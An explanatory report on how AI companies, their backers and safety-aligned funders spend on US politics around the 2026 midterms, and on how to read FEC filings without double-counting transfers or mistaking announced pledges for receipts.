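# Measuring political spending by the AI industry and by safety-aligned funders

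## Who spends money on AI policy and through which channels

Companies, investors, employees, nonprofits and philanthropies spend money to influence who wins office in the United States and what rules those officeholders write for artificial intelligence (AI). This spending rose sharply ahead of the November 3, 2026 midterm elections for the House, about a third of the Senate and many state offices. Two camps account for most of it. The light-regulation side wants few AI-specific rules, or a federal law that overrides state ones. The safety-aligned side wants binding safeguards on the companies that build the most powerful systems. Both have many proposals to contest. The nonprofit American Action Forum counted at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

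No single agency records all spending on AI policy. A donor can give to a candidate, pay for advertisements, hire lobbyists or fund a sympathetic nonprofit. Each type of spending appears in different records, and some may not be disclosed at all.

### Gifts to candidates and independent spending

The most direct channel is a gift to a candidate's campaign, which federal law caps. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which collects and publishes federal campaign finance reports, lists the caps in its chart *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). An individual may give each candidate up to $3,500 per election, and the primary and the general count as separate elections. Corporations may not give to federal candidates from their own treasuries, but a company may sponsor a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary gifts from its staff. Campaigns report to the FEC, and the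 public record includes the name, employer and occupation of anyone who gives more than $200, according to PolicyRisk, a website that summarizes federal law. Analysts can use the employer field to identify gifts from an AI company's staff.

Contribution caps keep this channel small. A hundred people giving the maximum for one primary would supply $350,000. The two largest AI networks spent $21.3 million for or against a single candidate, Alex Bores, in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

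Spending on that scale is legal because independent expenditures have no limit. The FEC's *Making independent expenditures* defines them as spending on messages that expressly urge the election or defeat of an identifiable candidate, made without consulting or cooperating with any candidate or party. "Smith for Congress" qualifies, as does any message that a reasonable person could read only as a call to elect or defeat someone. The advertisement must name the committee that bought it, but not the people who funded the committee.

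Corporations can spend their own money on independent political advocacy because of *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, which the Supreme Court decided on January 21, 2010. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to pay cable companies to offer a film about Hillary Clinton on demand during the 2008 presidential primaries, but federal law barred corporations from spending treasury money that way. According to the FEC's summary of the ruling, the Court treated the bar as a ban on political speech, which the government could justify only with a compelling reason and a narrow rule. The Court rejected the argument that the ban kept corporate wealth from distorting debate, because the First Amendment does not let Congress restrict speech based on the speaker's identity or wealth. Preventing corruption had justified limits on contributions to candidates in *Buckley v. Valeo*,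 but the Court held that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it, since a candidate who has not arranged the spending is less likely to trade a favor for it. The Court also rejected the argument that the ban protected shareholders who objected to the spending, because they could use the company's own voting procedures. The ruling left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. It also upheld the disclosure rules, which do not prevent anyone from speaking and which provide much of the data used to measure political spending.

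Two months later, a federal appeals court decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow wanted to pool individuals' money for independent expenditures, but the law capped each person's contributions to such a group at $5,000 a year. The court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently. The FEC notes that the court struck down the cap but kept the requirements to register and report. The two rulings led to super PACs, federal committees that may raise unlimited sums but must name their donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

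The Campaign Legal Center, which wants the rulings overturned, disputes the premise. It argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that super PAC money can determine who can mount a viable campaign and how the winner later treats a bill.

Almost anyone may fund a super PAC, but foreign nationals, national banks, federally chartered corporations and federal contractors may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. The ban on contractors matters for any AI company that sells to the government. Super PACs file quarterly or monthly reports that itemize donors and payees above $200, PolicyRisk explains. Large independent expenditures must be reported much sooner. Under the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee has 48 hours to report once its spending on a race reaches $10,000. From the 19th day before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000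 and the deadline to 24 hours.

The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that a super PAC must report its donors, but the original source of the money may stay hidden when the donor is a nonprofit.

### Nonprofits that need not name their donors

These nonprofits are mostly "social welfare" organizations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. They may do some election work and generally do not have to name their donors publicly, so journalists call their political spending dark money. Their main public record is an annual tax return, which appears well after the year it covers. A group that makes independent expenditures itself must also report them to the FEC. If it gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit as the donor.

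Under tax law, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit may not make supporting or opposing candidates its primary activity, which lawyers have typically taken to mean that this must be less than half of its spending, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. But many advertisements that feature politicians don't count as supporting or opposing a candidate. Transformer describes one from the safety-aligned nonprofit Public First Action that praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and told voters to call him and urge him to stand strong for AI safeguards. Because it did not tell anyone how to vote, it does not necessarily count as political activity for tax purposes.

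Election law requires disclosure of some of these messages based on when they air. Anyone who spends more than $10,000 in a year on broadcast, cable or satellite advertisements that name a federal candidate and air within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election must file a statement with the FEC. The rule doesn't cover the same advertisement if it runs earlier or only online.

### Lobbying, state committees and spending outside political reports

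Lobbying means paying people to press officials about laws and regulations. Under the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), companies with their own lobbyists report their expenses to Congress every quarter, and outside lobbying firms report what each client paid them. LDA reports list the issues and bills involved but do not divide the money among them, so Microsoft's total combines its spending on AI lobbying with its spending on tax lobbying.

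States run separate disclosure systems. In California, employers of lobbyists report quarterly to the secretary of state, while in New York, lobbyists report every two months to an ethics commission. Committees that spend on state elections also file with state authorities, and money can move between federal and state committees. Leading the Future, a federal super PAC, sent $3 million to a Florida state committee in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The FEC's records cover that payment, but only Florida's records can show how the committee then used the money.

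Some spending on AI policy, such as research grants, polling, conferences, and advertising about an issue rather than a candidate, falls under none of these systems. In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). This kind of persuasion can happen without producing an election or lobbying report.

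| Channel | Who reports, and to whom | How often | Donors public? | Amounts and purposes public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to candidates | Campaign, to the FEC | Quarterly, with extra reports near elections | Yes, above $200 | Each gift; campaign payments above $200 |
| Super PACs | Committee, to the FEC | Quarterly or monthly; 24 or 48 hours for large independent expenditures | Yes, but the donor may be a nonprofit | Yes, including the candidate helped or opposed |
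| 501(c)(4) nonprofits | Nonprofit, to the tax authority; to the FEC for its own independent expenditures | Yearly; quarterly or faster for independent expenditures | Generally no | Broad yearly categories; detail only for election spending |
| Federal lobbying | Company or lobbying firm, to Congress | Quarterly | Client named | One total; issues listed without a sum for each |
| State lobbying | Employer or lobbyist, to a state agency | Varies by state | Client named | Varies by state |
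| State election committees | Committee, to a state election authority | Varies by state | Usually | Usually |
| Grants and issue advertising | Often nobody; nonprofits and foundations file tax returns | Yearly at most | Seldom | Some grants, long afterward |

### The main groups

Two networks dominate the federal election money. A network here means a lead group together with the committees and nonprofits it funds or runs.

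Leading the Future heads the larger network, which favors light regulation. It launched in August 2025, and its main backers are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks political money, describes it as a deliberate copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, with which it shares a strategist. Leading the Future raises the money, and its affiliates run the advertising, Think Big in Democratic contests and American Mission in Republican ones. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had paid out roughly $52 million by early November 2026, including $20 million to each of these two affiliates. These payments are transfers within the network, so adding the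 committees' totals together counts them twice. A third affiliate, the super PAC Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers and began advertising only in mid-October. Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), runs issue campaigns and organizes supporters.

The Public First network formed some months after Leading the Future, to oppose it, and has a nonprofit rather than a super PAC at the top. That nonprofit is Public First Action, whose leaders include Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists three super PACs below it: Public First, which works with both parties; Jobs and Democracy, for Democrats; and Defending Our Values, for Republicans, under the former Utah congressman Chris Stewart. Leading the Future's large donors gave to a super PAC, so their names are on file. By Koltai's count, Public First Action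 had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, but for those sums the public record lists only the nonprofit, not its donors.

The Public First super PAC's finances are easier to trace. It raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter of 2026, much of it from Anthropic executives and employees, and passed nearly all of it to Jobs and Democracy, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. "Anthropic money" in a headline may refer to these donations or to the company's own, which go to the nonprofit on terms that Anthropic (2026) describes as barring any use of the money to influence a candidate's election.

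There are also smaller groups outside the two networks. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that Democratic organizers founded with support from tech workers, favors strong safety rules. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to choose whom to support by scoring lawmakers on their loyalty to President Trump's AI agenda.

Meta concentrates on state politics through its own committees, which the press generally calls super PACs. Anastasakos (2026), in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*, cites a *New York Times* report that Meta put $65 million into four of them and later took $25 million back. The largest is the American Technology Excellence Project, and a California group spent about $1.2 million supporting Xavier Becerra, the Democratic nominee for governor.

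AI companies also spend money on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61 percent more than a year earlier. For the first half of 2026, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, gives about $6.5 million for Google, $5 million for Microsoft, $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI. Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, while Anthropic's spending nearly tripled and OpenAI's nearly doubled. The newer firms' totals are probably a better measure of AI lobbying, since almost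 all their lobbying concerns AI.

### Four questions to ask of any figure

To interpret a dollar figure for AI politics, readers need to know whose money it counts, whether it measures donors' pledges, groups' receipts or spending, what period it covers, and which record it comes from.

The easiest distinction to blur is whose money is being counted. The Campaign Legal Center reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the midterms. Its list of donors includes both OpenAI's president and Anthropic, who fund opposing networks. The sum may fairly measure how much AI wealth entered politics, but it isn't either side's budget. Lobbying totals that include trade associations have the same problem. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (Issue One, 2026) includes them in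 its $20 million total for the first quarter of 2026.

A donor can cancel a pledge before paying it. Anastasakos writes that Brockman reportedly canceled a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future, so a total that included his pledge would have been $25 million too high. Refunds, such as Meta's, can also reduce receipts, and money still in a committee's account on election day has not been spent on advertisements.

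Spending figures from different articles can be hard to compare because they may cover different periods. Meta's $5.9 million is for three months, while Google's $6.5 million is for six.

Koltai cites FEC filings for the figure of $125 million in funding for Leading the Future's network, whereas Citation Needed listed $75.1 million in receipts for the lead committee on November 22, 2026. In April, Transformer had reported that the group claimed to have raised $125 million and had disclosed $50 million. The $125 million figure most likely began as an announcement, but it can be checked against a filing. Public First Action announced in June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), but no public filing could confirm that figure.

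## Reading federal election filings and adding them up without counting money twice

A super PAC files two kinds of financial report with the FEC. The periodic report, Form 3X, covers all the money it receives and spends over a fixed period, including bank interest and legal bills. The rapid report covers only independent expenditures and is due within 24 or 48 hours. Published figures for AI election money often mix the two, which is one reason the figures disagree.

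### What Form 3X contains

The cover page gives the committee's name and FEC number, the dates the report covers, and whether the report is new or amended. The summary page shows cash at the start of the period, total receipts, total disbursements and cash at the close. One column gives these figures for the reporting period and a second gives them for the calendar year to date. The year-to-date column restarts every January 1, so it can't be used as the total for a two-year election cycle.

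Numbered lines then break the totals down. Line 11 covers contributions and line 17 covers other income, such as interest. For spending, line 21 covers operating costs, line 23 contributions to candidates and other political committees, line 24 independent expenditures, and line 29 other disbursements. Schedules at the back list the individual entries. Schedule A lists donors, Schedule B lists payees and the purpose of each payment, and Schedule E lists each independent expenditure with the candidate it concerns. The payee on file may only be an intermediary. Campaign Legal Center (2026) alleges in a complaint that Leading the Future's affiliates Think Big and American Mission concealed who was actually receiving their money.

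Monthly reports are generally due on the 20th, but Leading the Future files quarterly. These were the main deadlines for a quarterly filer in 2026:

| Report | What it covers | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end 2025 | July 1 to December 31, 2025 | January 31 |
| First quarter | January 1 to March 31 | April 15 |
| Second quarter | April 1 to June 30 | July 15 |
| Third quarter | July 1 to September 30 | October 15 |
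| Pre-general, for committees active in the election | October 1 to 14 | October 22 |
| Post-general | October 15 to November 23 | December 3 |
| 48-hour report | Independent expenditures once they reach $10,000 on a race | Within 48 hours |
| 24-hour report | Independent expenditures of $1,000 or more on a race, in the last 20 days before the vote | Within 24 hours |

In odd-numbered years, a quarterly filer reports only twice, at the end of July and the end of January, which can delay disclosure by months. Andreessen Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million on August 22, 2025, but the committee did not file the report listing it until January 30, 2026.

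### Leading the Future's first two reports

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August 15 to December 31, 2025 shows $50,310,579.36 in receipts and $11,039,407.59 in disbursements. The committee started with no money, so it ended the year with $39,271,171.77. Its next *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), for January through March, starts with that balance and lists another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz.

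| Line | Aug. 15–Dec. 31, 2025 | Jan. 1–Mar. 31, 2026 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions (11) | $50,100,000.00 | $25,000,000.00 | $75,100,000.00 |
| Interest (17) | $210,579.36 | $225,222.23 | $435,801.59 |
| **Total receipts** | $50,310,579.36 | $25,225,222.23 | $75,535,801.59 |
| Operating costs (21) | $539,407.59 | $351,523.72 | $890,931.31 |
| To Think Big and American Mission (23) | $10,000,000.00 | $10,000,000.00 | $20,000,000.00 |
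| Independent expenditures (24) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Other disbursements (29) | $500,000.00 | $3,000,000.00 | $3,500,000.00 |
| **Total disbursements** | $11,039,407.59 | $13,351,523.72 | $24,390,931.31 |
| **Cash at close** | $39,271,171.77 | $51,144,870.28 | |

The committee paid out $24.4 million in seven and a half months and made no independent expenditures. About 82 percent of the money went to Think Big and American Mission. The $3.5 million on line 29 consists of $500,000 for Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, and $3 million for American Mission Florida, a state committee. Nearly all of the rest went to consultants, lawyers, insurers and an $89,000 poll.

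Leading the Future reported its $20 million in payments to affiliates as contributions, on line 23 of Form 3X. In both reports it entered zero on line 22, which is for transfers to affiliated committees, so an analyst who looks only at that line would wrongly conclude that the network moved no money internally.

Schedule A can also list the same money twice. It lists Andreessen Horowitz's first gift as $25 million from the firm's management company, then lists $12.5 million from each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. The founders' entries attribute the same gift to the firm's partners, and the form's subtotals exclude these entries. The second report repeats the pattern, so adding every donor line in the two reports gives $125.1 million, which is $50 million too much. That sum is close to the $125 million the group announced, but probably by coincidence, because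 the announcement covered money raised by the end of 2025 and the sum includes a gift from February 2026.

The employer field has gaps too. The first report lists OpenAI as Greg Brockman's employer, but Anna Brockman's entry has only a note that the committee had requested the information. A search for OpenAI would find $12.5 million of the couple's $25 million.

According to Axios' account of the July filing, Leading the Future gave another $10 million to each affiliate between April and June, bringing each affiliate's total to $20 million, and had roughly $31 million left. Its balance fell from $51.1 million by about the $20 million it transferred that quarter, so its other income and spending must have nearly canceled out. Citation Needed's late-November total matches the contributions reported by the end of March, which suggests that no large new donor had appeared since.

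### Why rapid reports and periodic reports disagree

The 24-hour and 48-hour reports show where the affiliates' money went soon after they spent it. Leading the Future sent Think Big $5 million on February 24, 2026. *All Activity*, part of the news outlet Transformer's campaign finance tracker, lists two Think Big expenditures against Alex Bores on March 16, one of $256,692 and one of $83,799. Those entries became public about a month before the quarterly reports were due.

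The deadline for a rapid report runs from the day the message reaches the public, which can differ from the day the committee pays for it. For example, a filing by Lead Left PAC (2026), a super PAC outside the AI networks, lists $42,667 for printing and postage in a Texas House race with two dates, May 5 and May 12. The form asks for the payment date and the distribution date. The committee filed on May 13, so May 12 is probably the distribution date.

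After an election, the rapid reports can be weeks more current than the periodic ones. In an extreme case from outside AI politics, PaidForPolitics' *Who funds Lower Costs Now?*, on a website that compiles FEC filings, shows $77.7 million in independent expenditures by the super PAC Lower Costs Now, but only $50.2 million raised and $35 million spent. The first figure runs through November 13, while the other two stop at October 14, the closing date of the pre-general report. The committee's later income and payments belonged in a report that wasn't due until December 3, so the gap doesn't mean it spent more than it had.

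Some differences remain even when the dates match, because committees often report an estimate first and the actual cost later. PaidForPolitics' *Late money*, a running list of these filings, includes a November 19 entry of $375 for design work, with a note that an October report had already given an estimate. Adding both amounts could count the same expense twice. The list also includes a small payment by Club for Growth Action for television production, labeled as coming from an advance on line 21. The committee had apparently recorded the advance as an operating cost and moved it to independent expenditures once the advertisement ran.

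An independent expenditure can also appear twice in FEC data, first in the rapid report and then in Schedule E of the periodic report. The safest method is to use the periodic reports up to their closing date and add rapid reports only for messages that appeared afterward.

### Taking transfers out

When a lead committee passes a contribution to an affiliate, the filings show two receipts and, once the affiliate spends the money, two disbursements. All four entries are correct, because each committee must report the money it receives and spends.

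The FEC's rankings make the overlap easy to miss. For 2025, the FEC lists Think Big, with $5.5 million in receipts, and American Mission, with $5.25 million, side by side among unrelated super PACs. The ranking doesn't show that $10 million of their combined $10.75 million came from Leading the Future. The FEC's *PAC Table 3a* (2026) shows that Think Big had spent only $118,350 on independent expenditures by the end of December.

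To find a network's real totals, an analyst lists its committees, picks one closing date for all of them, and identifies every payment from one listed committee to another. The calculation is then:

- Money raised from outside = the committees' combined receipts − transfers among them
- Money spent outside = the committees' combined disbursements − the same transfers
- Network cash = the committees' combined balances, with nothing subtracted

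For the committees combined, opening cash plus money raised from outside them, minus money spent outside them, should equal closing cash. If it doesn't, a report or a transfer is probably missing. It helps to match both sides of each transfer by date and committee number, because the recipient may not record a payment made at the end of one reporting period until the next.

At the end of June 2026, the calculation for contributions to the three committees looked like this:

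| Committee | Contributions reported | From Leading the Future | From outside donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.10 million | n/a | $75.10 million |
| Think Big | $20.50 million | $20.00 million | $0.50 million |
| American Mission | $20.25 million | $20.00 million | $0.25 million |
| Total | $115.85 million | $40.00 million | $75.85 million |

Simple addition overstates the money raised by more than half, and the error grows each time the lead committee moves money, even if no donor gives another dollar. Transformer's *Think Big* shows that Think Big had received $24.5 million from Leading the Future by October 14. The extra $4.5 million would raise the simple total to more than $120 million but leave the net figure unchanged.

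Even careful trackers can count transferred money twice. Citation Needed puts the network's combined fundraising at $80.8 million, including $5.5 million for Think Big. But Transformer lists only one outside donor to Think Big, the investor Ron Conway, who gave $500,000. The remaining $5 million equals Leading the Future's first payment to Think Big. Citation Needed most likely subtracted the later transfers but not that one, so $75.85 million is the better figure.

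A transfer between committees is counted twice only when the sum includes both the sender's and the recipient's receipts. Axios reported in April that Leading the Future had sent $13 million to affiliated groups in the first quarter, $3 million of it to the Florida committee. A federal total doesn't include the Florida committee's receipts, so it counts that $3 million only once. Subtracting the full $13 million from federal receipts will therefore produce a total that is $3 million too low.

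A combined total for the safety-aligned groups also has to exclude the Public First super PAC's transfer to Jobs and Democracy, to avoid counting it twice. That transfer makes up nearly all of the $3,362,442.42 in disbursements on the super PAC's second-quarter *Report of Receipts and Disbursements*. Jobs and Democracy also received almost $10 million that quarter from the nonprofit Public First Action, according to Axios. This money should stay in the total because the nonprofit's own income is not in any FEC total, so the money appears only once in the federal record.

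### Which stage of spending to measure

Even after netting, one network can have several correct totals. By the end of June, outside donors had given Leading the Future's network about $76 million, and the lead committee had passed $40 million to its two main affiliates. The network had spent more than $24 million on primary races by the same date, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Leading the Future itself still had roughly $31 million, and its affiliates had some money left. Adding these amounts would count money twice, since the affiliates paid for the primary campaigns largely out of the $40 million.

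Money raised is the best measure of what donors committed, and independent expenditures are the best measure of what the network spent openly for or against candidates. Transfers are a poor substitute for either. Leading the Future initially transferred equal sums to its Democratic and Republican affiliates, but by late November, according to Citation Needed, the network had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. It had spent another $8.2 million opposing one Democrat, Bores.

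Cash on hand shows how much a network could still spend on a given date. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of FEC records, reports that the network held $34 million in cash in late October. Subtracting that from the $75.85 million raised implies that about $42 million had left the network by then. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million in independent expenditures, even though its count covers several more weeks of advertising. The payments to Build American AI and the Florida committee explain most of the difference.

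The post-general report is the first periodic filing to cover the last weeks of the campaign, and its figures can differ considerably from those in earlier reports. Political Wire's *Trump's Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026), quoting the *New York Times*, reports that new filings on the evening of December 3 showed President Trump's super PAC had spent $471 million and had almost nothing left. Leading the Future's report for the same period supersedes its October balance, so it would be wrong to describe the $34 million as money the network saved for the next election before checking that report.

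### Common errors and how to spot them

Many errors come from treating disbursements as election spending. Transformer's page for Leading the Future listed $24.39 million as "Total Spent" through March 2026 but $0 in independent expenditures, so the money went to other groups and the committee's own costs. That total is easy to confuse with the $24 million the network spent on primaries through June, but the two figures measure different things over different periods.

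Total disbursements can exceed independent expenditures even at an affiliate that buys advertising. Think Big had disbursed $23.09 million by October 14 but had reported only $18.79 million in independent expenditures by December 1. At least $4.3 million of its payments by mid-October were therefore not reported as independent expenditures. Schedule B is the place to check what those payments were for, which could include overhead, polling or contributions to other groups.

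Mixed cut-off dates are easiest to spot when independent expenditures exceed total spending, as they did for Lower Costs Now, and harder to spot when the figures look plausible. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and had $34 million in cash across its network. The cash figure comes from a periodic report that closed before that date. Subtracting the $7.4 million from the $34 million would count some spending twice, because the cash balance already reflected it.

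A committee that files electronically amends Form 3X by submitting the whole report again, so adding the original and the amendment counts the entire period twice. Two filings with the same coverage dates usually indicate an amendment. An analyst who has only the outdated version may notice that its closing balance doesn't match the next report's opening balance. For Leading the Future's first two reports, these balances match to the cent. Saved tables can also become outdated. The FEC generated its 2025 table on March 17, 2026, so that copy cannot include later corrections.

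News summaries can introduce errors that the original filing corrects. NOTUS wrote that Leading the Future gave "$5 million each to two affiliated super PACs," then named both committees and Build American AI. A reader could take this to mean that Build American AI, a nonprofit, also received $5 million, but Schedule B shows that it received $500,000.

Finally, a total can miss a committee that formed late. Transformer's *Building the Future* lists $2.51 million in independent expenditures by December 1, all supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The same page shows $0 raised, spent and held because its data from periodic reports stop on September 30, before the committee began advertising. Counting only Think Big and American Mission would miss about 7 percent of the network's independent expenditures and nearly half of its support for Graham. If Leading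 the Future funded the new committee, that transfer also has to be subtracted.

Searching the rapid reports for unfamiliar committees that support the same candidates can help find these groups. Citation Needed identifies networks from FEC filings, records of transfers and public reporting, but trackers don't always agree on which committees belong. Transformer's *Race for the Future* places the committee of that name in Leading the Future's network, while Citation Needed's list of four committees omits it. The committee had reported no money through March, so the disagreement didn't affect the totals at that point, but it would if the committee later began to raise or spend money.

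## Checking announced war chests against reported receipts

Both AI networks have announced fundraising totals far larger than the sums in their federal filings. An announced total can include nonprofit money and unpaid pledges, while the FEC's figures cover only money that a registered committee has received, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean the networks exaggerated. To compare the two figures, an analyst has to match their dates and then work out how much of the gap could come from nonprofit money and how much from unpaid pledges.

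| Date | What the group announced | What federal filings show for that date |
|---|---|---|
| August 25, 2025 | Leading the Future: more than $100 million | $25.1 million received |
| December 31, 2025 | Leading the Future and affiliates: $125 million raised, $70 million in cash | $50.85 million from outside donors, $49.6 million in cash |
| March 31, 2026 | Leading the Future and affiliates: more than $140 million raised | $75.85 million from outside donors |
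| June 30, 2026 | Public First Action: more than $80 million raised | About $22 million spent on races or held by its super PACs |

### The $100 million launch

CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*, which drew on an August 25 press release, reported that Leading the Future was backed by more than $100 million "in contributions." Fortune (2025) called it a "$100 million super PAC network" the next day. By then the committee had received about a quarter of that amount. Its first report lists two gifts before the launch, $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity, both dated August 22. The Brockmans gave $25 million on September 12.

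Most of the rest was probably pledges. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Andreessen Horowitz eventually gave $50 million in two equal parts. Adding $850,000 from the three smaller donors in the network's filings brings the total to $100.85 million. This closely fits "more than $100 million", but the breakdown is an inference from later events.

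Later filings show whether a pledge was paid. The super PAC received Andreessen Horowitz's second $25 million on February 11, 2026. It did not receive the Brockmans' second $25 million, although it had told the *New York Times* in February to expect the money in the first quarter. In June, Greg Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" (quoted in Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The *Times* reported this on September 30, so for about three months anyone repeating the group's totals may have been counting $25 million that the donors no longer planned to give.

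Some groups at least signal that the money they announce may not have arrived. When the Fellowship PAC, a cryptocurrency super PAC, launched in September 2025, its press release described its $100 million as "committed," as White shows in *Posts tagged #Tech Influence Watch*.

### What the $125 million probably contained

On January 30, 2026, two news outlets published totals for Leading the Future's network that differed by about $74 million. NOTUS reported that $125 million was raised in the second half of 2025, a figure it attributed to the committee. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported $50.8 million, based on the new FEC filings.

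Several possible causes explain little or none of it:

- **Different periods.** Both figures run to December 31, and the committee's first report starts only in August, so there was no earlier money to include.
- **Donors to the affiliates.** Bloomberg Law's figure already includes them. They gave only $750,000.
- **Transfers counted twice.** The lead committee sent $10.5 million to its affiliates and Build American AI in 2025. Counting that money again would bring the total to only about $61 million.

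The remaining explanations are unpaid pledges and money held outside the federal committees. Cash figures help distinguish the two, because an unpaid pledge adds to a fundraising total but not to a bank balance. Leading the Future said its groups had $70 million in cash at the end of the year, while the federal committees reported $49.6 million. If the group's statement was accurate, about $20 million was held outside those committees, most likely in Build American AI.

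If the $125 million included no pledges, the groups outside the FEC system would have raised $74 million in less than five months and spent about $54 million of it. That is hard to believe, given that the network's super PACs reported only $37.3 million in independent expenditures over the whole cycle up to late November 2026. If the total instead included the $50 million that Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans had yet to pay, the other groups would have raised about $24 million and spent about $4 million, which is much more plausible for a network that had just started.

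### Whether the February gifts were already in the total

The next announcement supports the same reading. Leading the Future said it had raised $15 million in the first quarter of 2026, bringing its total to $140 million, according to Benzinga, citing CNBC (Axios reported "more than $140 million"). But the committee's filing for that quarter lists $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz alone. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) cites the same figure from the filing.

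If all $25 million had been new, the total would have reached $150 million rather than $140 million. At least $10 million of it was therefore probably already in the $125 million, and the cash figures suggest that all of it was. Dropping the Brockmans' pledge from the total could also explain the lower figure, but then the group would have needed $40 million in new money to reach $140 million, which seems inconsistent with its own figure of $15 million for the quarter.

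If the February gifts weren't new, the $15 million came from somewhere else. It doesn't appear among the outside contributions to Leading the Future, Think Big or American Mission, so it was either money held by other groups or another round of pledges. The two announcements would then break down roughly as follows:

| Part of the total | $125 million, end of 2025 | $140 million, end of March 2026 |
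|---|---|---|
| Outside contributions in federal filings | $50.85 million | $75.85 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz's second gift, not yet paid | $25 million | Now in the row above |
| The Brockmans' second gift, never paid | $25 million | $25 million |
| Remainder, in no federal filing | About $24 million | About $39 million |

Only the first row comes directly from filings. The pledges are inferences, and the remainder is what is left after subtracting them. On this reading, the network had received at most about $115 million by the end of March, of which the public can check $76 million. If the announcements left out the Brockmans' pledge, the unexplained remainder rises to about $64 million.

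Build American AI's annual tax returns, which must show how much it raised, could narrow that range. A return showing about $24 million for 2025 would strongly support the breakdown above, while one showing $70 million would overturn it.

### Public First Action's $80 million

Public First's founders set out to raise $50 million, according to ThreatCluster's *Techcrunch Pro-AI Super PACs and Counter Groups Emerge Amid AI Regulation Debate*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article. That figure is a fundraising target, so it should never appear in a column of receipts.

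In April 2026, Brad Carson told Axios that Public First Action had more than $50 million in cash. Its three super PACs had reported about $2.8 million between them at the end of March. At the end of June, the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios. A person familiar with the matter said none of the new money came from Anthropic, which had given $20 million earlier in the year.

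Federal filings can confirm only part of the announced total. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that the network had spent $20 million on races by the end of June. The three super PACs still had about $2.1 million in cash, according to balances Axios reported, which brings the sum to about $22 million. Anthropic disclosed its own $20 million, which shouldn't overlap with that sum because its terms rule out election spending. The remaining $38 million or so has no public record.

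An analyst can also check whether the group's own statements are consistent. By its account, it had more than $50 million in the bank in April and had raised about $60 million before the last ten days of June. Both can be true only if it had spent or passed on no more than roughly $10 million by mid-April, which seems reasonable for a network whose super PACs had so far worked in a limited number of primaries. But both figures come from the group itself, and either could include pledges.

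*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that the smaller Guardrails Alliance had raised $11.7 million "between its super PAC and 501(c)(4)." This is also a combined total, and only the super PAC's share can be checked against FEC filings.

### How an announcement becomes a "reported" figure

NOTUS attributed the $125 million figure to the committee, but later articles often did not. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported it as the amount that Leading the Future "plans to spend" in 2026, although the group had said only two weeks earlier that it had $70 million in cash. The headline also misdescribes Anthropic's gift, whose terms barred its use in candidate elections.

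The placement of a figure can also obscure its source. Common Dreams described a website that uses FEC filings to track Leading the Future and, in the same sentence, said that the group had raised $125 million. A reader would naturally assume that the total came from the filings too. A topic page on the *Washington Times* website, which credits its text to Wikipedia, says that the network "has received over $140 million," although that sum probably included an unpaid pledge.

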